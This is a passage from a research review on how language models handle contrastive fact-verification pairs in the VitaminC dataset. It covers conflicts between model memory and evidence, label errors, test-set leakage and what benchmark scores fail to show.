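Aarnes and Setty tested GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash only on edited claims, so their study does not show how well leading models handle the number pairs. These models would presumably do at least as well as an 8-billion-parameter model that gets nearly 97 per cent of its usable answers right. The closest tests of recent models use VitaminC for other tasks.

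*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on 250 claims from VitaminC's contrastive pairs. For the conflicting cases, the researchers joined the supporting and refuting evidence into one text, so the right response was to report a conflict. The models chose one side in 24 to 38 per cent of these cases. Three of the four gave an unwarranted verdict even more often when the evidence was insufficient, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so equally often in both situations. The test shows that models can be too ready to give a definite verdict, but it was not limited to numbers and did not measure whether models would change their verdict if they saw the two versions separately.

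*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) gave models sets of 24 to 32 VitaminC claims containing two to six contradictions, and asked them to return the largest subset without a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed almost all the contradictions but kept only 62 per cent of the claims it should have kept. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57 per cent of them, and about a third of the claims it returned did not belong in the subset. On similar sets built from FEVER, Opus 4.6 kept at least 98 per cent of the claims it should have kept, and at most 2 per cent of the claims it returned did not belong.

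The researchers suggest that VitaminC's contradictions are harder to see because they depend on small factual details. But Opus 4.6 did much better with a procedure that divides the set and repeatedly asks whether a smaller group of claims is consistent. With this procedure, it kept 97 per cent of the right claims, and fewer than 2 per cent of those it returned did not belong. The model could evidently recognise most of the contradictions once it had few enough claims to search, and a single revision pair requires it to compare only one claim with one sentence at a time.

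## Changing the name in the evidence

Many Wikipedia edits replace one name with another, and a claim about such an edit needs no arithmetic. One VitaminC revision changes the owner of the television channel Cartoon Network from Turner Broadcasting System to Warner Bros. Entertainment. With one claim for each owner, the four combinations are:

| | Before: Turner is the owner | After: Warner Bros. is the owner |
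|---|---|---|
| Turner owns Cartoon Network. | supports | refutes |
| Warner Bros. owns Cartoon Network. | refutes | supports |

The layout is the same as for the German case counts, but here a model can get all four verdicts right by matching words. It can answer "supports" when the sentence contains the owner named in the claim and "refutes" when it doesn't. For numbers, annotators could prevent this by writing "more than 400". Names have no equivalent threshold, so annotators can at most use an alias or a description.

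Names are harder than numbers in other ways. A count of 444 rules out a count of 349, but one owner does not rule out another, because companies can share a channel or belong to each other. The model has to distinguish names for the same thing from names for related things or rivals. It may also confirm the claim because it learned in pre-training that Turner owns the channel, regardless of the owner given in the evidence. These problems matter because about a quarter of VitaminC's real claims and more than half of its synthetic ones concern entities.

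### GPT-3 on Cartoon Network and Diego Corrales

Schuster and colleagues gave GPT-3 the claim that Turner owns Cartoon Network, with four versions of the evidence. They wrote the last two themselves.

| Owner according to the evidence | GPT-3's answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turner Broadcasting System | true | true |
| Warner Bros. Entertainment | neither | false |
| The Walt Disney Company | neither | false |
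| The Walt Disney Company, as the only owner | neither | false |

They accept "neither" for Warner Bros. because Turner merged in 1996 with the company later called WarnerMedia, the parent of Warner Bros. Disney has no such connection. GPT-3 could still have been allowing for joint ownership, but the last sentence rules that out, and its answer stayed the same.

Memory alone does not explain these answers, because a model relying only on memory would have output "true" each time. The prompt may have contributed, since none of its six solved examples showed a claim that was false because the evidence gave a different name. The two false claims in those examples were about a number of downloads and a film's reviews.

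GPT-3 did better on a claim that the boxer Diego Corrales had a Puerto Rican father and a Dominican mother. It confirmed the claim when the evidence agreed, and rejected it when the evidence described his father as African American and his mother as Mexican. A model that only matched words would also get both cases right, because the claim repeats both nationalities from the supporting sentence. When Schuster and colleagues had GPT-3 write a claim about the new version of that sentence, it combined the Puerto Rican father from the old version with the Mexican mother from the new one.

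These exploratory results come from only two edits, so they can't show how often GPT-3 failed on names, let alone how later models do.

### Memory against evidence in question answering

Most experiments with swapped names ask the model a question instead of giving it a claim. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought, the model still answered "Germany".

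Their program found questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, and replaced that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of original answers it then gives and p_s the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

A model that gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/70, or 29 per cent.

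The main model was T5, a network that reads and writes text, fine-tuned on questions that people had typed into Google. Its ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from its training data and 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared in that data, but only 1.5 per cent on questions with unfamiliar answers. So most of the interfering memory came from fine-tuning, not pre-training. Larger versions were worse, with the ratio on familiar answers rising from under 15 per cent at 60 million weights to at least 50 per cent at 11 billion.

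Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent. This is close to what Schuster and colleagues did with revision pairs, and it had a similar effect.

The quality of the training passages also mattered, apparently because a model learns to use evidence if the evidence was useful in training. T5 had trained with one retrieved passage per question, and the less often those passages contained the answer, the more it relied on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained with several passages at a time had ratios below 3.6 per cent on the same kind of question and below 8.5 per cent on trivia.

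In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested prompted language models on 1,294 questions, including 200 about people's names and 200 about places. They altered each of these names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The other questions concerned drug doses, sports records, years and numbers in the news.

One question was where Ivan Rybovalov was born, and the right answer is Simferopol. Without a document, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv. When the document gave Sevastopol, GPT-4o repeated it. When the document gave "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o answered Simferopol, presumably because it recognised the distorted name. Across the dataset, models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth, and less likely to adopt one when they had been confident of their own answer.

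The table gives percentages for all six subjects together.

| Model | Used a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own right answer | Used a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
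| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

Wu and colleagues count the first column as errors. Those answers would be correct in a test like VitaminC, which scores answers only against the given evidence, and Claude Opus would come last. The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-4 followed documents more often when told to adhere strictly to them than when told to use its own judgement.

Later work differs on how strong the conflict is. *HalluLens* (2025) describes an earlier test, FaithEval, in which models often relied on common knowledge when a passage contradicted it, and newer models were not necessarily better. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues expected a similar result but found only a weak effect. They had models write sentences in four languages from true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects.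 False facts lowered the average score for faithfulness to the input by 0.05 on a five-point scale. They also found that the effect would have looked larger if they had used a less suitable model as judge.

A study cited in *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, offers a partial explanation. Models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their memory if it was the only evidence, but when they also had a passage that agreed with their memory, they tended to follow that one. A VitaminC item contains a single sentence of evidence, so memory should interfere less than in a search that returns several documents.

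### Memory against evidence in verification

These results do not carry over directly to fact-checking. In question answering, the model must produce a name and can copy one from the passage. In verification, the claim already contains a name, often the one the model remembers, so memory and the claim may both conflict with the evidence. A wrong verdict also gives less information about the cause of the error than a wrong answer does. A model that wrongly outputs "supports" may have relied on the old fact, treated two names as the same thing, or favoured that verdict in general.

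*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies a task closer to verification. Language models often grade other models' answers by comparing them with a reference answer. When the researchers replaced the references with wrong ones, the graders often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* also reports on neuron activity in a fact-checking model. About 73 per cent of the neurons active when the model judged from evidence were also active when it judged from memory. This overlap is weak evidence of interference, because many of the shared neurons may just process language.

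Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first had seven language models repeatedly judge claims from QuanTemp and the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes without evidence. They counted a model as confident about a claim if it always gave the same verdict. They then used GPT-4o to falsify the real evidence, either by replacing key entities or by rewriting its meaning.

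The table shows the percentage of confident verdicts that evidence changed. It leaves out Mistral-7B, which was confident about only 6 per cent of the claims.

| Model | Right verdict, false evidence | Wrong verdict, true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 51 | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 25 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 70 | 31 |

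Sun and colleagues want the first figure to be low and the second to be high, so DeepSeek-V3 does best by their standard. Under VitaminC's rule, both figures should be high, and Llama 3 would do best on false evidence.

Both columns measure more than memory. GPT-4o mini changed 60 per cent of its correct verdicts but only 25 per cent of its wrong ones, so a general tendency to keep its verdicts does not fully explain the results. GPT-4o may have written false evidence that addressed the claim more directly than the real evidence did. If GPT-4o replaced an entity that did not matter to the claim, keeping the same verdict was correct.

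The same caution applies to the comparison between kinds of false evidence. All the models except Llama 3 kept their correct verdicts more often after an entity swap than after a rewrite, possibly because changing a name leaves the rest of the passage intact, and that text may still favour the old verdict. In VitaminC the evidence is one sentence, so a name change leaves less text to support the old verdict.

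Sun and colleagues know what each model would have answered without evidence. In question answering, *Task Matters* (2025) similarly begins by asking the model which answers it considers correct. VitaminC has no such step, so its scores don't distinguish failures caused by memory from those caused by misreading.

### Names that are close but distinct

A model can also fail by accepting a claim that uses the wrong name when that name appears in the evidence. Computer-written summaries contain many such errors. One summary of a news story said that a "quadriplegic man Nyia Parler" had been left in the woods, but Parler was the man's mother. The article mentions both people, so checking that the name appears in it does not reveal the mistake.

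Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a BERT model called FactCC to catch errors like this. Their program took a sentence from a news article as the claim and replaced a name in it with another name from the same article. It also made claims by swapping numbers or pronouns, or by adding a negation. It paraphrased sentences to make claims that were still correct. This produced about a million training examples, roughly half of them false.

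On 503 sentences from real summaries, FactCC scored 74 per cent, with correct and incorrect sentences weighted equally. BERT trained on FEVER scored 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. However, FactCC had also been trained on the kind of news articles used in the test, and Kryściński and colleagues do not give separate results for name swaps. The edits were also made to the claims, so the experiment does not show whether a model would respond to a changed name in the article.

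Some of the swaps were probably too easy. The program treated people, places and institutions as one group, so it turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a model can reject without reading the article. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) notes that such methods assume their artificial errors will be useful examples of non-factual summaries.

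In *FaVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2021) found more natural confusions in ambiguous questions people typed into Google. Someone who asks when a film was made could mean when it was filmed (2000) or when it was released (2001). Pairing each meaning with its own year gives two true claims, and swapping the years gives two false ones. For questions with only one answer, they used a wrong answer from a question-answering model, such as Dominic Toretto instead of Deckard Shaw. Another model turned the questions and answers into 188,000 claims.

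One false claim in *FaVIQ* puts the actress Judi Bowker in the 2012 film *Wrath of the Titans*, but she was in *Clash of the Titans* in 1981. In a sample of 30 false claims, 18 depended on a similar confusion between close but distinct entities, events or properties. The best model in 2021 judged 65 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 95 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The models had to check the claims against the whole of Wikipedia, so some of their errors may come from the search. Like FactCC, *FaVIQ* changes the claim and not the evidence.

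### Are names easier than numbers?

None of these experiments compares changed names with changed numbers on VitaminC's pairs. Aarnes and Setty tested only pairs with a changed number. The ALBERT models scored higher on the synthetic revisions, which are mostly about entities, but those revisions also differ from the real ones in other ways, so the scores don't establish whether changed names are easier than changed numbers.

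Results from question answering suggest that numbers are sometimes, but not always, harder for models than names. When given a correct document, GPT-4o correctly answered 99 per cent of the *ClashEval* questions about people's names, 99 per cent of those about years, 92.5 per cent of those about places and 86 per cent of those about drug doses.

Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied on memory more when the original answer was a number or date than when it was a name. That result comes from deliberately absurd swaps, such as a person's name in place of a year, which make the passage implausible and give good reason not to rely on it. An editor who updates a case count replaces one number with another, so the passage stays plausible.

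A direct comparison would take fairly little work. Aarnes and Setty found quantities with spaCy, a program that also labels people, places and organisations. The same program could pick out pairs in which only a name changes. Someone would then have to separate the claims that copy the name from those that don't, or the test would mostly reward word matching.

### When the evidence is fictional

VitaminC's synthetic revisions contain false statements, and a model gets credit for accepting them as evidence. Schuster and colleagues want the verdict to depend on the evidence sentence, so that a model will also follow the source when a fact really changes. *Judging Against the Reference* defends its swapped answers similarly, arguing that a grader's job is to apply the reference it receives, even if the reference looks wrong.

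Wu and colleagues argue that a deployed model should not blindly repeat what it is given. They mention Google's AI summaries, which advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. A fact-checker given those pages could follow its evidence correctly and still confirm the false claims.

A model may be unable to tell a correct update from an error, because both can contradict what it learned. If it learned that Turner owns Cartoon Network, sentences naming Warner Bros. and Disney as the owner both conflict with that, though only the Warner Bros. sentence comes from a real edit. A model that disregards the invented owner may therefore disregard the new one too.

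Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off using true claims about events after the models' training. Given correct evidence, Llama 3 accepted 95 per cent of the claims it had confidently rejected, but Phi-4 accepted only 24 per cent. False evidence also misled Llama 3 more often than any other model. The trade-off is not absolute, however. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus was the hardest to mislead and still used about 90 per cent of the correct documents when its own answer was wrong. But many of the errors in that test were comical names or values ten times too large, which are easier to spot than most real edits.

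Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose between memory and evidence. The model judges the claim several times with the evidence and several times without it, each time giving a probability pᵢ that the claim is true. The instability of each set is

J = H(mean of pᵢ) − mean of H(pᵢ)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). J is zero if every run gives the same probability, and grows as the runs disagree. The system uses the verdict from memory if J without evidence is lower than J with evidence by more than about 0.07, and otherwise uses the verdict from the evidence.

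With this method, Qwen3-32B gave the true verdict for 69 per cent of claims when the evidence was correct and 57 per cent when it was false. If the false evidence reversed the verdict each time, that 57 per cent would count as mistakes under VitaminC's rule.

Much of the dispute disappears if a system judges separately whether the text supports the claim and whether there is reason to doubt the text. Kryściński and colleagues similarly distinguish agreement with a source from truth. VitaminC tests only whether the text supports the claim, and following the text is the right policy for that. But none of its three verdicts can flag doubtful text, so a model can flag a fictional sentence only by giving a verdict that is scored as wrong.

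## What a score on these pairs does not show

The best model that Aarnes and Setty trained got about 210 of the 11,887 numerical VitaminC items wrong. With so few errors, flaws in the test can affect scores as much as differences between models do. Even a perfect score would not show how well a model handles longer evidence or evidence it has to find itself.

### Wrong labels

A VitaminC label usually reflects what the annotator meant to write. The annotator wrote each claim to fit one version of a sentence and not the other, so if a claim fits both, one of its two labels is wrong. In an example from Nahum and colleagues, the evidence is a report that the British government and the NHS have set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The claim repeats this in slightly different words but is labeled as not supported by the evidence.

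The error rate of 8.1 per cent comes from only 160 items, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to about 13.5 per cent. The check may also have missed some errors, because the researchers reread only the items on which the combined verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differed from the label. They would not have caught a mistake that the models shared with the annotator. On the other hand, some of the errors they found may be matters of judgement. Across the four datasets they studied, the two researchers at first agreed on only 76 per cent of the disputed items, and on 93 per cent after discussing them.

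Wrong labels do more damage to pair accuracy than to item accuracy, because a single one makes a perfect reader fail the whole pair. If a share ε of the items have wrong labels and no pair contains two of them, a perfect reader's pair accuracy is

P = 1 − 2ε

With ε at 4.4 per cent, this is 91.2 per cent. Aarnes and Setty's best model reached 97.2 per cent on the numerical pairs, so either those pairs have fewer labelling errors than the rest of VitaminC or the model learned to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

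Nahum and colleagues found some evidence that models can learn such mistakes. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the original labels of the four datasets. When they corrected the test labels, its accuracy fell from 76 to 73 per cent, while GPT-4's rose from 73 to 83. But the comparison favours GPT-4, because the researchers could correct a label only where the combined verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differed from it. Since there were only two possible labels, every corrected label matched that verdict. A second DeBERTa model, trained beforehand on inference data, stayed at 87 per cent.

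Agreement between people gives another point of comparison. Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

VitaminC's kappa is 0.71. Given the mix of labels in the sample the annotators judged, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is about 0.42, which makes the observed agreement (P_o) about 0.83. Two people therefore gave the same verdict about 83 per cent of the time, while the best model agrees with the labels on 98 per cent of the numerical items. The difference is not necessarily suspicious, because the numerical items exclude the verdict "not enough information", whose border with "refutes" is partly a convention, and because people make careless mistakes. But the two points by which the model falls short of 100 do not measure the distance between it and a careful human reader.

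Small differences between models' scores are even harder to interpret. The model trained on both datasets scored 0.6 points higher in pair accuracy than the one trained only on revisions, a difference of about 31 of the 5,227 pairs. Correcting a few dozen labels could reverse the models' ranking.

Finding the wrong labels need not cost much. Running GPT-4 on all 640 items in the study cost about $4.50 per prompt. When the language models were more than 95 per cent confident in a different label, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. For the numerical pairs, someone could start by rereading the 210 or so items where the best model disagreed with the label, though this would again miss any wrong labels that the model agreed with.

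### Test items in the training data

Dixit and Pandey (2026) report an even higher VitaminC score in *R2VC*, 99.8 per cent, for a system built around an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As they describe it, the system receives only a claim and searches English Wikipedia for passages. The language model then writes 16 candidate verdicts from different selections of those passages. An inference model helps choose among the candidates, and the system answers "uncertain" if its confidence is too low.

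Dixit and Pandey describe VitaminC as a dataset with three verdicts, but the numbers of items they report match VitaminC without its "not enough information" items:

| Portion | All VitaminC items | "Not enough information" | Remainder | Items in *R2VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 370,653 | 52,981 | 317,672 | 317,672 |
| Validation | 63,054 | 9,042 | 54,012 | 54,012 |
| Test | 55,197 | 7,268 | 47,929 | 47,929 |

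Three exact matches can hardly be a coincidence, so the test had only two correct verdicts. That makes it easier than the one Schuster and colleagues used.

A more serious problem is that Dixit and Pandey say they fine-tuned the language model on "all splits" of the dataset, which would include the test items. They report about 25,000 steps for one pass through the data, with 16 examples per step. One pass would take 19,855 steps on the training split alone, 23,230 on the training and validation splits, and 26,226 on all three. The reported number is consistent with training on the test items but doesn't prove it.

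But leakage cannot explain the score if the system really saw only the claim. The pairing that held a claim-only classifier to 50 per cent limits this system too. Without the undecided items, a claim occurs either with both verdicts or only with "supports", so a system that gives a claim the same verdict each time can get only one item right per claim. There are about as many claims as supported items, so its accuracy cannot exceed

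27,664 / 47,929 ≈ 57.7 per cent

Searching Wikipedia does not raise this limit, because the claim does not indicate which version of the sentence the label refers to. Memorising the test items does not raise it either, because the model would remember most claims with both labels. Yet Dixit and Pandey report 84.2 per cent for the language model with only the claim and no search, and 99.8 per cent for the full system.

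The test must therefore have differed from the description. The model may have received the evidence sentence, in which case training on the same items would inflate its score. Or the test may have included only one item per claim, and so no contrastive pairs.

Other figures in the paper are also doubtful. A table in the appendix gives the same system a score of 97.5 per cent instead of 99.8, and several other tables there carry a note that they contain placeholder values. The first four components added to the system each raise accuracy by 1.99 or 2.00 points on VitaminC and by 1.69 or 1.70 on FEVER, and measured results are rarely so regular. The 99.8 per cent score is therefore not usable evidence of how well a model reads revisions.

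Aarnes and Setty's 98 per cent does not have this problem, because they trained on items from VitaminC's training portion, which shares no articles with the test portion. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use VitaminC to test a method of sorting passages into supporting and refuting evidence. They found that none of the validation portion's 18,836 case numbers, which group related items, appear in the training portion.

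Keeping the articles separate does not prevent overlap with pre-training. GPT-3's training text included English Wikipedia, and later models may also have been trained on old versions of its articles or on VitaminC itself, which has been public since 2021. Having memorised one version of a fact does not help a model with a contrastive pair, and having memorised both helps little because the test supplies the sentences anyway. But VitaminC also contains the claims and their verdicts, so a model that memorised it could pass a pair without comparing the claim with the sentence.

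Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised a dataset would tend to repeat its wrong labels. The combined verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differed from the label on 28 of 160 VitaminC items, so those models had probably not memorised most of the labels. This is not evidence about newer models. A cleaner test would pair newly written claims with Wikipedia edits made after a model's training ended.

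### Evidence that someone else has found

The median evidence text is 26 words long in the numerical part of VitaminC and 535 in QuanTemp. Aarnes and Setty report that Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning, got 91 per cent of the VitaminC items right. That figure counts 704 unusable answers as errors. Excluding them, as the QuanTemp results do, raises it to about 97 per cent. On QuanTemp's unedited claims, Qwen3-8B got 86 per cent of the true ones and 94 per cent of the false ones right, while GPT-5.4 Pro got 78 and 95 per cent.

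Length is only one possible reason for the lower scores. Claims by politicians are often less precise than claims written for a dataset, and an article may discuss several related figures. Both tests give the model the right document, which a working fact-checker usually has to find.

Dixit and Pandey sorted 250 of their system's errors by cause. Failed searches were the largest group, and the most common failure was retrieving a passage about a different entity with a similar name. The system assigned higher confidence to these wrong verdicts than to its other errors. Revision pairs cannot reveal this weakness because the sentence they supply is nearly always about the subject of the claim.

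Dixit and Pandey chose the 250 errors to cover different datasets and levels of confidence, so the proportions may not hold for all of the system's errors. They also compared the system's accuracy when it had to search with its accuracy when it received the right documents:

| Dataset | With search (%) | With the right documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| WiCE, Wikipedia claims with the sources they cite | 76.9 | 84.3 |
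| HoVer, claims that need several articles | 61.4 | 73.3 |

Supplying the right documents removed only two of the 15 points of error on FEVER, which suggests that failed searches did not cause most of the errors. Searching seems to matter more on WiCE and HoVer, but these figures are tentative too, given the problems with the VitaminC results.

Jenkins and Cardei ran a small test with a live search. They turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, retrieved eight passages for each by keyword search, and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer. They then split the answers into 194 statements. The search had found no supporting passage for 176 of these, but their method marked more than half of those 176 as supported. It never abstained on the 142 statements that had no evidence either way. Most of the 194 statements were remarks about missing information, so this is an extreme case, but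 it shows that a method tuned on VitaminC can give confident verdicts when the search has failed.

### Popular English articles from early 2020

Schuster and colleagues selected VitaminC's articles in the first half of 2020, and about 15 per cent of the real claims concern COVID-19. Articles on the pandemic in different countries often report case counts in similar words. A model can therefore be trained on a sentence about one country and tested on a nearly identical sentence about another, even though the training and test sets share no articles. Reporting accuracy separately for the COVID-19 claims would show how much this similarity helps.

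Using Wikipedia also leaves out some of the difficulties of fact-checking. Schuster and colleagues chose it partly because its editors aim for neutrality and usually correct popular pages quickly. A fact-checker working with news reports or social media also has to judge whether the source is reliable.

The dataset is only in English. Aarnes and Setty tested their models in Spanish, but they changed the numbers in the claims, not the evidence. They note that languages differ in their decimal separators and in how numbers are written out. In Spanish, for example, "1.500" can mean one thousand five hundred, so a model that reads it as one and a half could get a comparison wrong even if it handles the English pairs well.

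### When both versions count as evidence

Schuster and colleagues show a model one version of a sentence at a time. Jenkins and Cardei instead pool all the versions linked to a claim with six unrelated passages. Their method returns one set of passages that support the claim and another that refute it, so that a person can inspect both.

One of their examples is the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of the evidence gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. Each figure is one case from the limit, so the pair is an unusually strict test of whether a model compares the numbers. The method put each version in the correct set.

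The method starts with an inference model that estimates the probability p that a passage supports the claim. Each passage gets a score of 1 − p, so a low score means strong support. Jenkins and Cardei take n claims whose supporting passages they know, and record the lowest score among those passages for each claim. They then sort these n scores and use the k-th smallest as a threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

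and α is the acceptable failure rate. For a new claim, the supporting set contains every passage that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 known claims and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new claim comes from the same kind of data, its best supporting passage is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set will include a supporting passage at least 90 per cent of the time. The refuting set works the same way.

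On 2,000 VitaminC claims with a target of 90 per cent, the sets included a supporting passage for 92.1 per cent of the claims that had one, and a refuting passage for 92.9 per cent of the claims that had one. But the guarantee depends on setting the threshold on similar data. When the threshold was set on FEVER, the method found a supporting passage for only 77.9 per cent of the VitaminC claims.

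Jenkins and Cardei also report the accuracy of a single verdict per claim, but for only 804 of the 2,000 claims. The other 1,196 have both supporting and refuting evidence in the pool, so neither verdict is uniquely correct. In the original test, the single sentence supplied with each claim determines the correct verdict.

This exclusion removes the claims that make VitaminC useful. Of the 804 claims that remain, 803 are supported and one is refuted, because the annotators gave almost every claim a supporting sentence. Always answering "supports" would score 99.9 per cent. The two-sided method scores 87 per cent, and a version that cannot answer "refutes" scores 95. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge the problem and compare verdicts on FEVER instead, where the two-sided method scores 80 per cent and the other version scores 58.

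Two papers can therefore both report accuracy on VitaminC but measure quite different things. Neither design tests whether a model can identify the current version. Someone asking how many cases Germany has had needs the later count, but both tests treat the old and new sentences as equally good evidence.

### Consistency across more than two versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests current models with a measure similar to pair accuracy but stricter. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and a model passes a question only if it answers correctly on repeated tries and on close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent under the stricter rule.

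If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets k answers in a row right with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.97 and k = 5, that probability is about 0.86. Occasional random mistakes could therefore produce a fall of this size. By the same calculation, a model that is right on 98.25 per cent of the numerical VitaminC items would check 20 such claims without a mistake only about 70 per cent of the time.

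The benchmark's results have limited relevance to fact-checking with text, because 73 per cent of the wrong answers were due to visual perception, and comparing a claim with a sentence involves no pictures. The benchmark's scoring rule is more relevant. Aarnes and Setty report only one run for each model, at a setting that nearly eliminates random variation, so their results do not show how often a verdict would change between runs.

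A score on these pairs also does not show whether a model would give the same verdict if the claim said "over 400" or "at least 401" instead of "more than 400". Reworded evidence would be easy to find among the edits that VitaminC's annotators labelled as not changing the facts. If researchers added claims to those edits, they could test whether a model keeps its verdict when only the wording of the evidence changes.
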